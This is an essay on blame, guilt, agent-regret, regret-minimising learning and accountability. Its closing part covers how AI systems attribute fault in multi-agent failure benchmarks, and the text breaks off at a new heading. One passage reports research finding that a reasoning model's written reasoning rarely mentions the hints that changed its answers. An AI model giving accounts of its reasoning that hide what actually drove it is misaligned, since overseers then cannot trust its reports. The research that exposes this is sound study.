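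In his *culpable control* model, published in 2000, Mark Alicke proposed that people often decide whom they want to blame and then exaggerate that person's control over what happened. In an experiment he published in 1992, people read about a man who caused an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. They considered him more of a cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine, although the accident was the same. They might have assumed that a man with cocaine drives more recklessly, which would be a reasonable inference. But if they disliked him more, and that was the only reason, they let their judgment of his character change their judgment of what caused the accident.

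Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe described a more orderly process in "A Theory of Blame" (2014). People first ask whether someone caused the event and then whether he did it intentionally. If he did, they consider his reasons. If he did not, they ask whether he should and could have prevented it. This closely resembles what a rational investigator would do. Monroe and Malle later tested this account in six experiments (2019) by giving people new information after their first judgment. People lowered their blame in response to mitigating facts about as readily as they raised it in response to damning ones, which is hard to explain if they were mainly looking for excuses to blame. But they showed bias when judging members of another group.

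Both accounts may be right, but about different situations. People seem to weigh evidence about fault fairly well when they expect to justify themselves, and less well when they don't. A perfectly rational agent would have to weigh the evidence well even when no one would ask it for a justification.

In seven experiments published in 2015, Samuel Johnson and Lance Rips found that people held someone more responsible for an outcome if she had chosen the best available way of achieving it than if she had passed over a better one. They concluded that people tend to expect others to choose optimally. Among perfectly rational agents, this expectation would be correct and would make fault easier to diagnose. If Ben always chooses the best means to his ends, Ann can infer something about what he wants from a missed check. If Ben is an ordinary person, the same assumption could lead her to mistake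 forgetfulness for indifference.

### Punishing results in order to teach

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2008 study by Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by what the agent believed and intended. When they decide how much to punish someone, they also consider what the act caused. Outcome bias might explain this, but Justin Martin and Cushman suggested in "The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck" (2016) that it may serve a purpose. They think punishment teaches people how to behave, and that it can teach better when it depends on results than when it depends on intentions. Intentions are hard to see and easy to lie about, and someone who means well may still need to learn to be more careful.

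In an earlier experiment by Martin and Cushman, one player divided money with another using a partly random device, so a generous player could end up making a stingy division. When the second player could punish or reward the divider, their response depended a good deal on the amount they received. When they could instead switch to a new partner, their decision depended almost entirely on what the divider had intended. This makes sense if punishment is for changing behavior and switching is for avoiding people who will behave badly in future.

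Suppose Ben drains the pump every evening, and this sometimes floods Ann's field, where he never goes. If she charges him only when he floods it on purpose, he will never pay, and he may never find out that anything is wrong. If she charges him for every flood, he learns that something he does is causing damage, and he has a reason to try other ways of draining it, even if she doesn't know which way is best. Strict liability has the same advantage when only one side can prevent the harm.

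But Ann could also just tell Ben about the floods, which would be enough if he were fully reasons-responsive. A self-interested Ben would believe her if he could see the damage himself, but he would not care unless she charged him. The charge would then work as an incentive, because he already knows what he is doing to her field. Martin and Cushman's argument is most persuasive for agents who learn slowly from experience, as people and other animals do.

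Punishing results works badly for ordinary people when harm is rare. Suppose a reckless driver hits someone once in 10,000 trips. If he makes two trips a day, he will drive for almost 14 years, on average, before he is first penalized. A perfectly rational driver who knew the odds and the penalty would take them into account on his first trip. An ordinary driver would probably learn faster from fines for speeding, although whoever set the fines would already have to know that speeding was dangerous.

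## Would a rational agent blame itself?

A reckless driver who hits someone will probably blame himself, perhaps more harshly than a court would. Epictetus thought a fully educated person would blame neither himself nor anyone else. But "blaming oneself" can mean several things, and a rational agent might have reason to do only some of them.

Suppose Ann checks the pump, but it is in such a bad state that no check could have stopped it from failing. She may *wish she had chosen otherwise*, since staying in bed would have saved her 3. But she has no reason to *judge that she chose badly*, because she could not have known the check would be useless. Even a perfectly rational agent would often have such wishes, since good decisions sometimes turn out worse than the alternatives. Ben may judge that he was wrong to break his promise and still be glad that he stayed in bed.

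*Guilt* is pain at having done wrong. *Agent-regret* is pain at having brought about something bad, whether or not one was at fault.

### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams introduced the term "agent-regret" in his essay "Moral Luck" (1976). A sober, attentive lorry driver, travelling at a safe speed, runs over a child who darts out in front of him. He is causally but not morally responsible for the child's death. His friends will tell him it was not his fault, but Williams thought they would have some doubts about him if he agreed too readily. They expect him to feel worse than a bystander would. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, discusses Williams's remark that only an "insane concept of rationality" would rule such feelings out.

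Agent-regret, the regret a person feels about something they did, doesn't have to involve a mistake. If a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own, he would be wrong to feel guilty, but he can still feel agent-regret because he killed her. An impartial critic could object that her death would have been just as bad if another lorry had hit her, so it is odd for him to feel worse because it was his.

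One answer is that the driver's position really is different, because he knows what happened and the parents may want to hear it from him. But a rational agent could recognise this and go to see them without feeling any special pain.

Fully reasons-responsive agents could have accurate agent-regret even if they had never done anything to feel guilty about. For instance, if Ben cracks a brittle seal during a careful check, he has reason to tell Ann and help mend the pump, because he broke it. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* mentions David Enoch's suggestion that people have a similar feeling when their country or someone they love does something terrible, although their causal connection to it is more remote.

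### A second pain

Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that repentance does not arise from reason, and that anyone who repents is doubly wretched because he is overcome first by a bad desire and then by pain. Bittner took up the same question in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?* (1992). According to Briley in *The Normative Justifications of Regret* (2019), Bittner objected that regret simply adds another pain to the first. For example, if Ben's laziness ruins Ann's harvest, his misery does not restore any of it.

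Many psychologists would reply that guilt makes people repair the harm they have done. Chris Moore argues in Dalhousie University's *Book Talk* (2026) that this is why guilt is good for us even though it hurts. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* similarly describes guilt as protecting relationships, and distinguishes it from shame, in which people condemn themselves and not just something they did.

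Spinoza could accept most of this. He granted that because people seldom live by reason, repentance does them more good than harm. But he argued that reason alone can lead us to do anything that an emotion leads us to do. Suppose Ben wronged Ann years ago and has since become fully reasons-responsive. He will compensate her because he owes it to her, and doesn't need to feel bad first. Nietzsche similarly wrote in *The Gay Science* that a thinker treats his own actions as experiments and learns from their success or failure.

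R. Jay Wallace replies differently to Bittner. He thinks that part of valuing something is being prone to distress when it comes to harm. If so, Ben's pain is not a second misfortune, because he could not lose it and still care just as much about Ann's harvest. This is plausible for human beings, but an agent with a different nature might show that it cared in other ways, such as working hard to save next year's harvest.

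Wallace's reply also supports sorrow better than it supports guilt. If guilt includes the thought that one deserves to suffer, scepticism about desert counts against guilt as much as against resentment. Pereboom suggests that sceptics can instead feel sorrow at having done wrong and resolve not to do it again. Ben could feel such sorrow without being mistaken, whether or not anyone deserves to suffer.

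### Taking responsibility

Williams's driver was blameless, but Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, considers two drivers who both neglected to have their brakes inspected, which raises their risk of an accident by ten percent. One kills a child, and afterwards he has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning and makes an appointment to have his brakes fixed.

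Wolf agrees that the two drivers are equally at fault and deserve equal blame. It seems to follow that they should feel equally guilty, but she doubts that any single amount of guilt would suit both. We would be appalled if the first driver felt as little guilt as the second, and we would worry about the second driver's mental health if he tormented himself like the first. A compromise seems wrong for both.

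Wolf explains this by describing a virtue that has no name. People who have it take more responsibility for the results of their actions than an impartial observer would assign to them. For example, someone who breaks a vase offers to pay for it even if it is unclear whether he was at fault. Only the first driver has an occasion to show this virtue. His friends should try to console him, but she thinks he ought to feel bad enough, at least at first, to need consoling.

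She gives two reasons for calling this a virtue. One is that it resembles generosity. Generosity would appeal to any rational agent that cared about the victims, but it is a reason to help the family, not to have nightmares. The other is that people inevitably affect one another by accident, so someone who identifies only with his own will, and treats everything else as external to him, engages less fully with the people around him.

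It is harder to tell whether this second reason applies to a perfectly rational agent. The agent would know that its actions had unintended effects, and it could take an interest in them without feeling worse about itself. But it would have a practical reason to follow something like Wolf's rule. If a vase breaks in a crowded room and everyone is equally willing to pay, they may all wait for somebody else to offer. A rule that the person who broke it should offer first solves this problem without anyone having to establish fault.

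Wolf considers whether guilt should match a person's fault while agent-regret should match the harm. She finds this too neat, because the two feelings tend to blend and no principle determines how much pain a given fault calls for. An agent that could separate its own feelings might be able to match them this way. It would judge itself exactly as harshly in the first driver's place as in the second's, but would feel more sorrow and have more to do in the first's.

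### Regret as a number

In the mathematical theory of learning, "regret" is a quantity and need not involve any feeling. It is the amount the best fixed alternative would have earned, minus the amount the learner actually earned. If *u* is the learner's payoff, its regret is

(the highest total of *u* from playing one action every time) − (the total *u* received),

with the other players' moves held fixed.

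Suppose Ann and Ben both check the pump for ten seasons. Ann gets 1 each season, or 10 in total. If she had skipped every time while Ben went on checking, she would have got 20. Her regret is therefore 20 − 10 = 10, although she has kept her promise every season.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) studies *regret-matching*, a way of learning from this quantity. In one version, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to their regret for not having always played it, and ignores actions that would have done no better. Ann's regret is 10 for skipping and 0 for checking, so she is certain to skip in the eleventh season. In the long run, a player who follows this rule will do at least as well on average as if they had played the best single action throughout, whatever the other players do.

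Their main version is more gradual. The player starts from its last action, *j*. For each other action, *k*, it works out how much more it would have earned per season by playing *k* whenever it played *j*. Call this average regret *R*(*j*, *k*), and count it as 0 if *k* would have done worse. The player then switches to *k* with probability

*R*(*j*, *k*) / μ,

and otherwise repeats *j*. The constant μ must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating *j*. Ann's average regret for checking instead of skipping is 1, so if μ is 5, she has a one-in-five chance of skipping next season. Once she skips, she never checks again, because checking in the seasons when she skipped would always have earned her less.

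Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows this rule, the pattern of play almost surely approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. A correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, somewhat as traffic lights tell drivers when to go. The recommendations form an equilibrium if nobody can gain by ignoring theirs while the others follow their own. With the pump, Ann and Ben each gain 1 by ignoring any recommendation to check. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both to skip, which is what they learn to do.

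Each then gets 0 a season instead of 1, but their average regret shrinks towards zero because either would have got −1 by checking alone. A learner that minimises this kind of regret therefore learns to break a promise that guilt would have encouraged it to keep.

This is partly because Ann counts only her own payoffs. If she minded Ben's losses as much as her own, every skip would leave her 1 worse off by her own standards, and regret-matching would lead her to check. The calculation also assumes that Ben would have gone on checking whatever she did. If he would have stopped for good after her first skip, skipping every season would have earned her only 2, and she was right to check even for selfish reasons. In that case Ann has no *policy regret*, a measure that Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed in 2012 to take such reactions into account.

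### Which choice was to blame?

To calculate her regret, Ann has to know what she would have earned by acting differently. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts Hart and Mas-Colell's rule for a player who knows only its own actions and payoffs. Such a player can use the seasons when it skipped to estimate what skipping would have earned, after correcting for how likely it was to choose each action. It therefore has to skip occasionally.

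When a result follows a series of choices, a learner also has to work out which of them mattered. Someone who loses a long game of chess, for example, can't tell from the loss alone which move to change. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, discussed this *credit assignment problem* in 1961.

One solution is *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton described in 1988. The learner doesn't wait for the final result, but keeps predicting it and notices when the prediction changes. Suppose Ann looks after a pump by herself for a year:

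| | Predicted chance that the pump survives the year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Start of the year** | 0.9 | |
| **Ann fits a cheap seal** | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| **Ann checks the pump** | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| **The pump fails** | 0 | −0.7 |

If her predictions are accurate, she should regard the seal as a mistake, the check as helpful, and the remaining 0.7 as bad luck. If the pump had survived, the final change would have been +0.3, but fitting the cheap seal would still have been a mistake. Someone who assigned credit this way would avoid the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in their students.

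However, Ann bases her predictions mainly on results. Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction a little towards the one that follows it, so a failure slightly lowers her estimate of how well a checked pump performs. Unless it already knew all the probabilities, an agent that wanted to improve through experience would need some way of tracing results back to its own choices.

This part of self-blame doesn't have to hurt, and it doesn't depend on having wronged anyone. Ann would do the same analysis if the cheap seal had harmed only her. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides have suggested that guilt is a by-product of such learning. In their example, you refuse to share food with your sister and she falls ill from hunger. A burst of bad feeling then makes you reconsider how much weight to give her welfare.

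The online essay *Guilt* objects that people also feel guilty when their plans succeed. A man who murders his brother to inherit the throne may become king and still feel guilty. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that the murder succeeded only by the standards he had at the time, and that the result was terrible if he now gives his brother's life more weight. But this reply implies that guilt can change what a person values, whereas credit assignment only helps an agent get more of what it already values.

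### When guilt and apology can evolve

Ben may learn from his mistake without Ann being able to tell. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models how guilt might help with this. Pairs of players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, they have a fixed chance of playing again, and in most of the analysis players do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time.

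Such accidents are dangerous for players who stop cooperating for good after one defection, as Ann once threatened to do. If two of them play 20 rounds, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one accident. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare five strategies:

- **Cooperators** always cooperate.
- **Defectors** always defect.
- **Grim triggers** cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for good.
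- **Guilt-prone players** behave like grim triggers, but apologise when they defect by accident and forgive partners who apologise.
- **Fakers** always defect and then apologise.

Every apology has a cost. Guilt-prone players always convince each other, while fakers succeed only with some probability.

If fakers always succeeded, a faker could get a payoff of 3 from a guilt-prone partner in every round, minus whatever it lost by apologizing. Two guilt-prone players get about 2 each, so an apology would have to reduce the faker's payoff by more than 1 to leave it worse off than they are. Guilt-prone players would rarely take this loss, because they rarely defect.

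Now suppose that each fake apology works 95% of the time and that pairs play 20 rounds on average. A faker can expect to exploit a guilt-prone partner for about 10.3 rounds before the partner stops believing the apologies, and then both defect for the remaining 9.7. Ignoring accidents, the faker earns 3 × 10.3 + 9.7 = 40.6 before any deduction for apologies, compared with 40 for a guilt-prone player. Deducting even 0.1 per apology would make faking a bad strategy.

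When these conditions hold, guilt-proneness is *evolutionarily stable*, which means that a few players using another strategy cannot spread through a population of guilt-prone players. But a population of defectors is always stable too, so which strategy takes over depends on how common each was at the start. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations, without grim triggers, to see how often guilt-proneness would evolve. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt-proneness evolved most often if apologizing reduced a player's payoff by 0.4. When they worked 90% of the time, the best reduction was 0.2. When they worked less often than that, any reduction made guilt-proneness less likely to evolve.

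Guilt is therefore most likely to take over when partners expect a long relationship, guilt is hard to fake, and apologizing lowers a player's payoff only slightly or moderately. It also helps if fakers have to give up more than others to be believed. When apologies lower payoffs only slightly, adding grim triggers helps guilt-prone players, because grim triggers do particular damage to defectors and fakers. When apologies lower payoffs a lot, grim triggers do so well themselves that guilt is less likely to take over.

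The model does not explain how apologising and forgiving became part of one strategy. It also represents only behaviour, which an emotion other than guilt might produce. Kurth criticises a different evolutionary account, by Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem, for failing to distinguish guilt from shame. Rosenstock and O'Connor take it for granted that people feel guilt and ask what could have made it useful. They do not claim that guilt was the only way to get these benefits.

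Coherent maximisers could therefore apologise without feeling anything. If Ben misses a check because his alarm clock breaks, he can pay Ann enough to show that he expects to keep the bargain in future. She should accept if the payment is too large to be worthwhile for someone who meant to skip again. If Ben can prove that the clock was broken and that he has bought a better one, he may not have to pay anything.

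## Is accountability part of being a rational agent?

When Ben pays Ann for a check he missed, he gives her evidence that he will keep the bargain in future. Neither of them has to think that he *owed* her the payment, or that she was entitled to ask why he missed the check. Coherent maximisers can make such arrangements when they benefit from them and do without them otherwise. Several philosophers, most of them influenced by Kant, argue that accountability is not optional in this way, because it comes with making decisions and dealing with other agents.

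### Deciding alone and together

Korsgaard (1992), in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, starts by arguing that everyone holds themselves responsible when deciding what to do. Suppose Marilyn had a poor and insecure childhood, and that such childhoods tend to make people selfish. A social scientist can use this to explain her selfish acts. But when Marilyn is deciding whether to do something selfish, her childhood is not a reason to do it. She has to choose on the basis of reasons and regard the choice as hers.

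Korsgaard next extends this to other people and other times. If Ann regarded only her present self as responsible, she could predict what Ben would do, but she could not decide anything with him. Accepting a promise, making a friend and getting married all require two people to share their reasons, and Ann can share hers only with someone she expects to treat reasons rationally. She must also be prepared to blame him if he seriously fails her, but Korsgaard thinks this blame is secondary and Ann's willingness to take a chance on him is essential.

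Korsgaard illustrates this with an example of Parfit's. A young Russian nobleman who is a socialist plans to give away much of the land he will inherit. He expects to become more conservative, so he asks his wife to hold him to the plan even if he later says he has changed his mind. Korsgaard thinks he wrongs his wife, because he predicts his future views instead of taking responsibility for them, and leaves her to decide alone. He may be treating his wife badly, but someone who knows that his values will change, and can't prevent it, doesn't seem irrational for committing himself in advance.

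According to Korsgaard, holding someone responsible is something we decide to do, and the facts guide that decision without settling it. She imagines a man who has become distrustful after many heartbreaks. His friend may reasonably overlook this, while the woman whose love he always distrusts may reasonably refuse to. If Korsgaard is right, two perfectly rational agents could agree on every fact about his behaviour and still respond to it differently, without either making a mistake.

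### Demands and threats

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, starts with a man standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain and to sympathise. This would give him a reason to move, but anyone else who could relieve your pain would have the same reason to help. You could also *demand* that he move. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you can complain if he ignores it. The demand then gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which depends on one person's authority to address a demand to another.

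The crucial step in Darwall's argument concerns what someone must assume to make a demand. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. The threat of detention alone would give the private a reason to do them, but not the kind of reason an order is supposed to give. In giving the order, the sergeant assumes that he can recognise her authority, hold himself to the order, and see for himself that he would be to blame for disobeying without an excuse. Darwall concludes that she must regard him as sharing a more basic authority with her, which free and rational people have to make demands of one another and of themselves.

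In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, Korsgaard (2007) doubts that this follows. A commander and a soldier might both believe that rank is in itself a reason for inferiors to obey. The commander could then give orders, and the soldier could accept them as reasons, without either thinking they were equals in any respect.

### Strangers

Scanlon's view that blame responds to damaged relationships seems not to cover blame between strangers, since a car thief usually has no relationship with the owner to damage.

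Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a *moral relationship* because they can respond to reasons, even if they have never met and feel nothing for each other. The thief has failed to show the concern that this relationship requires, so the owner has grounds to trust him less or be less willing to help him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Sher doubts that any such relationship explains why the owner may blame the thief, since the thief's wrongdoing might be enough.

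Scanlon's account of blame suits a rational agent that feels no resentment, because the victim of a theft can withdraw her trust from the thief without getting angry. But a coherent maximiser also stops trusting thieves, whether or not it thinks it has a moral relationship with them.

### The sensible knave

In 1751 David Hume described a "sensible knave" who thinks honesty is usually the best policy but makes an exception whenever he can safely profit from one. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument that would satisfy such a man. A hypothetical agent, Ann, is even more detached. She is a coherent maximiser who predicts what Ben will do and rewards or penalises him when this benefits her, but she never thinks he owes her anything.

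Ann makes decisions and regards them as her own, so she accepts the first part of Korsgaard's argument. But she needs a reason to take the same view of Ben. Korsgaard answers that the moral law requires us to treat other people as ends in themselves, and says that all her reasons for holding others responsible are "moral and practical ones". Ann gives no weight to moral reasons. She will never have the kind of friendship Korsgaard describes, but if she doesn't want one, she is not being incoherent.

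Korsgaard also defends an argument of Kant's that might seem to apply to Ann. If you must keep your promises because God commands it, that is only because you must obey God, which also needs an explanation. The explanations have to end with a principle that binds us unconditionally. Kant thought such a principle could bind us only through its form, as something we must will as a law for everyone.

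Ann can answer that she simply wants water and isn't unconditionally required to want it. Even if she thought everyone ought to pursue their own ends, she could accept this as a universal law without owing Ben anything, just as a chess player can agree that her opponent ought to try to win. And Korsgaard grants that an agent's authority over herself shows at most that she owes it to *herself* to treat others in a certain way.

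Darwall admits that it is possible to avoid making demands. He imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet and thinks he has the strongest possible reason to do so, but denies that anyone has the authority to demand it. Darwall thinks this man is consistent, though the man can't believe that others have a right to his care. Ann is consistent in the same way, because her penalties are threats that don't presuppose any authority. According to Korsgaard, Darwall cites the fact that even Stalin felt resentment as evidence of how hard it is to stop making demands, but concedes that stopping would not be incoherent.

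Darwall also cannot appeal to Ann's interests, because he holds that the benefits of being able to hold people responsible are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that anyone has the authority to do it. When Dall'Agnol (2006), in *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, suggested to him that his view was compatible with egoism, Darwall considered whether people might all agree to renounce their claims on one another. He replied that they could not sensibly choose this from an impartial point of view, since everyone is vulnerable and sometimes needs help. But coherence does not require Ann to be impartial, and she may be the strongest person in the village.

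In the thin sense of rationality, Ann lacks a concern but makes no error. Whether she makes one in the thick sense depends on a much older dispute. Kantians think moral reasons apply to all people, regardless of what those people want. If so, Ann is overlooking some of her reasons. Bernard Williams thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to decide to do it. On his view, Ann may have no moral reasons to overlook.

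### Irrational or to blame?

Suppose the Kantians are right. Everyone who knowingly does wrong then fails to respond to a reason, so we should be able to criticise every wrongdoer as irrational. Strandberg (2021), in *Moral blame and rational criticism*, thinks this is implausible, although it seems to follow from two common assumptions:

1. Someone is to blame for an act only if she knew the facts and had a sufficiently strong reason not to do it.
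2. Someone who has a sufficiently strong reason not to do something, and knows the facts, will be most motivated not to do it if she is rational.
3. So someone who is to blame for an act was irrational to be most motivated to do it.

In one of Strandberg's examples, a computer technician called Beatrix transfers taxpayers' money to her secret bank account, after carefully working out how to keep anyone from ever finding out. It seems right to call her greedy but odd to call her stupid. In another, Betty breaks into Anne's house and beats her so badly that she never fully recovers. If Anne later learns that Betty planned the attack meticulously, she will not resent Betty any less, and may resent her more. This would be strange if Anne's resentment involved thinking that Betty had reasoned badly.

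Strandberg suggests two ways to avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second assumption. One is to say that rationality is only coherence and has no necessary connection with reasons. The other is to say that moral reasons can make it rational to do something without making it irrational not to.

His examples may not force us to do either. We can admire Beatrix's method while criticising her decision to use it, just as we might admire a brilliant game of chess played by a doctor who should have been at work. Strandberg objects that if the theft was irrational because of its bad consequences, we can't also praise the skill that produced them. But her method can still be an effective way to carry out the theft, even if the theft has bad consequences.

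He is right, however, that Anne is not accusing Betty of irrationality. People often criticise one another's reasoning without resentment. A heavy smoker may ignore a very strong reason to quit, and his friends may call him crazy, but they are more likely to worry about him than to feel wronged. Failing to respond to a reason is therefore not enough to make moral blame appropriate.

Darwall's explanation of what is missing is that, although logic requires us not to contradict ourselves, other people normally have no authority to demand that we comply. If Ben's beliefs about the pump contradict one another, he is irrational but has not wronged anyone. But if he and Ann are trying to work out together what is wrong with the pump, she can complain about his sloppy thinking because they have taken on a common task. She can also complain about a broken promise because he made the promise to her.

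### Are the arguments circular?

All these arguments work better if Ann is fully reasons-responsive, since she then recognises Ben's claims on her if they are reasons. But this is largely true by definition. It would be circular to answer the knave by defining rational agents as those who recognise all moral reasons and then counting accountability among those reasons. Darwall more or less accepts this, since he thinks conclusions about authority and accountability can follow only from premises that already involve those ideas.

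Darwall's arguments still give us grounds to think that a fully reasons-responsive agent would recognize other people's claims on her, unlike the man who keeps off people's feet. If Ann checked the pump every season because water is valuable and promises matter, but didn't think that Ben was entitled to her check, then by these arguments she would be missing something. People who have a claim on us can also waive it. If Ann's back hurts and she wants to stay in bed, she can ask Ben to release her from her promise, and he can decide whether to. Even people who never did wrong could use this power.

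A utilitarian might object that Ann only has to compare her pain with Ben's need for water, and that asking him is just a good way to find out how much he needs it. The disagreement is about whether claims are reasons in their own right. That is a question in moral philosophy, and calling an agent "perfectly rational" does not answer it.

### Giving up excuses

Philip Pettit instead tries to derive accountability from self-interest. In *The Birth of Ethics* (2015), he imagines a community called Erewhon whose members can talk and rely on one another but have no moral concepts. The first step of his argument, as explained in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concerns excuses. If Ben says he intends to check the pump and then doesn't, he can say that he misread his own mind or that he has since changed it. Pettit argues that people can gain by ruling out such excuses in advance. They *avow*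 an attitude when they give up the first excuse, and *pledge* it when they give up both.

Suppose, for example, that Ben's good name is worth 1.5 to him, and that he gains 1 by skipping a check. If he merely reports that he intends to check, and his neighbours would accept one of these excuses half the time, he expects to lose only 0.75 by skipping, so he skips. If he has pledged to check, neither excuse is available. He would lose the full 1.5, so he checks. Ann can therefore rely on his pledge where she could not rely on his report, and this makes him a more attractive partner. (He can still plead that he was in hospital, which is not an excuse about his own mind.)

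If Ben breaks his pledge, his neighbours can say that he failed to keep his word and had no excuse they accept, which is already close to finding fault. Metapsychology's *The Birth of Ethics* adds that people in Erewhon can also come to avow and pledge things on behalf of a group. Pettit thinks that from there they would develop ideas of what is desirable, and eventually of responsibility. In *The Birth of Ethics* he describes people as appropriate targets of praise and blame when they choose with an unimpaired capacity to recognise and act on considerations of desirability. *Counterfactual genealogy and metaethics* points out that he claims only that something very like ethics would have developed in the conditions he describes, not that ethics actually developed this way.

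Unlike the Kantian arguments, Pettit's gives a coherent maximiser a reason to take part. However, Hume's knave would make pledges in Erewhon like everyone else and break them whenever nobody could find out, because he would have staked only his reputation. Pettit can explain why people would hold one another to their word, but his explanation doesn't show that someone who can cheat safely has a reason not to.

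The explanation also depends on people being unable to read one another's minds. If the villagers could read Ben like a computer program, they would already know whether he was going to check next season. They would learn nothing new about him if he broke a pledge, so breaking it would not damage his reputation, and making it would give them no more reason to trust him. Pettit's argument is about creatures like us, who have to rely on what others say about themselves.

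### Companies

A company can also make pledges, through the people who speak for it, but presumably it has no feelings of its own. In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit argued that a company can still be fit to answer for what it does. He thought that any agent is fit to do so if it faces a choice between options that differ in moral value, can judge their value, and has enough control to choose based on that judgment.

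Companies face such choices all the time. Pettit's three workers together approved a pay cut that each of them opposed. He takes the fact that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views as a sign that the group can be an agent in its own right. The group can judge moral questions if its procedures let members raise them, and it can act on its judgments by telling its members what to do.

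One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish. Pettit argued that if we hold only individuals responsible, some of the responsibility for such disasters may be assigned to no one, and people will have an incentive to arrange their affairs so that this happens. He wanted to hold companies responsible as well as their members. Braham and van Hees would instead look harder for that unassigned responsibility among the members.

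If Pettit is right, an agent can be accountable without feeling anything. Darwall describes guilt as part of holding oneself responsible, but says that people naturally express it by admitting fault, apologising and making amends. A ferry company can do all three, and can also change its safety checks. It can't feel the remorse that Fricker thinks is the aim of blame, although its managers can. The victims' families may therefore find its apology hollow, but they can still demand an explanation and reject a bad one.

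A company might, however, consider safety only when accidents threaten its profits. It would then treat fines as a business expense, as the detached Ann would, and demands would change its behavior only if they affected its profits. It may still deserve blame. If its directors could change the procedures so that safety counted for its own sake, the company has the ability to respond to such reasons and is failing to use it. Pettit also thought that holding a group responsible can prompt it to develop this ability, as it does with children. If nobody inside the company could change its procedures, though, outsiders could only regulate it or shut it down.

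## How do present AI systems reason about fault?

An AI system, like a company, can admit a fault, apologise and change how it works, whether or not it feels anything. Most current systems run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce more of it. An AI *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in steps. People now ask these systems who was at fault when software fails, friends quarrel or the systems themselves make mistakes.

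AI models usually give reasons for their verdicts about fault, but those may not be the reasons that produced the verdicts. In a 2025 paper, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer of the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A model's verdict about fault is therefore better evidence of what it will conclude in similar cases than of why it reaches that conclusion.

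### Which agent caused the failure?

Developers often split a task among several AI agents. One might search the web while another writes code. If the result is wrong, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that tests whether language models can work this out. Experts marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The model reads a record of the run and has to name the agent that made this error and the step where it occurred.

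In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the agents had to count the films common to two rankings. One agent fetched the right table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing the rankings, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six.

This task is narrower than determining fault. It requires identifying which agent made the mistake that mattered, but not judging whether that agent had an excuse or could reasonably have done better.

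Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the task directly to recent models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table compares two of these models with two purpose-built systems. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a small model and had another model repeatedly revise its training and the software around it. *ReCast* (2026) describes a program that scores each step using a language model's internal activity. Short runs average 9 steps and long runs average 29.

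| | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| **CoEvo-RSI** | 62% | 45% | 68% | 29% |
| **ReCast** | – | 45% | – | 33% |

Random guessing finds the decisive step about 16% of the time in short runs and 6% in long ones. The models do much better but still miss it in most long runs. Judging by the percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested the first two models on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences in the table mean little.

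Deng and colleagues' method has the best results across both kinds of run, correctly identifying 72.3% of agents and 52.7% of steps. It maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0% for a method that first narrows the record down to likely candidates. Without such methods, Claude Opus 5 averages about 71% and 46%, weighted by the number of runs of each kind. The special methods therefore seem to help more with finding the step than the agent.

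Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 the whole record and asked for the decisive error. Its answer was the exact step in only 18% of runs, but it was within three steps in 69%, compared with 72% for their full method. A developer who only wants to know where to start looking may not need the full method.

Models are better at locating an error when researchers have planted it. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run and then inserted a mistake, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. On a sample of these, Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent 85% of the time and the right step 80%. *ReCast* reports 91% for steps, after training on other runs from the same collection. Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent only 45% of the time and the right step 33% on Who&When, so planted mistakes may be easier to recognise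 than the ones agents make on their own.

### Is there a single culprit?

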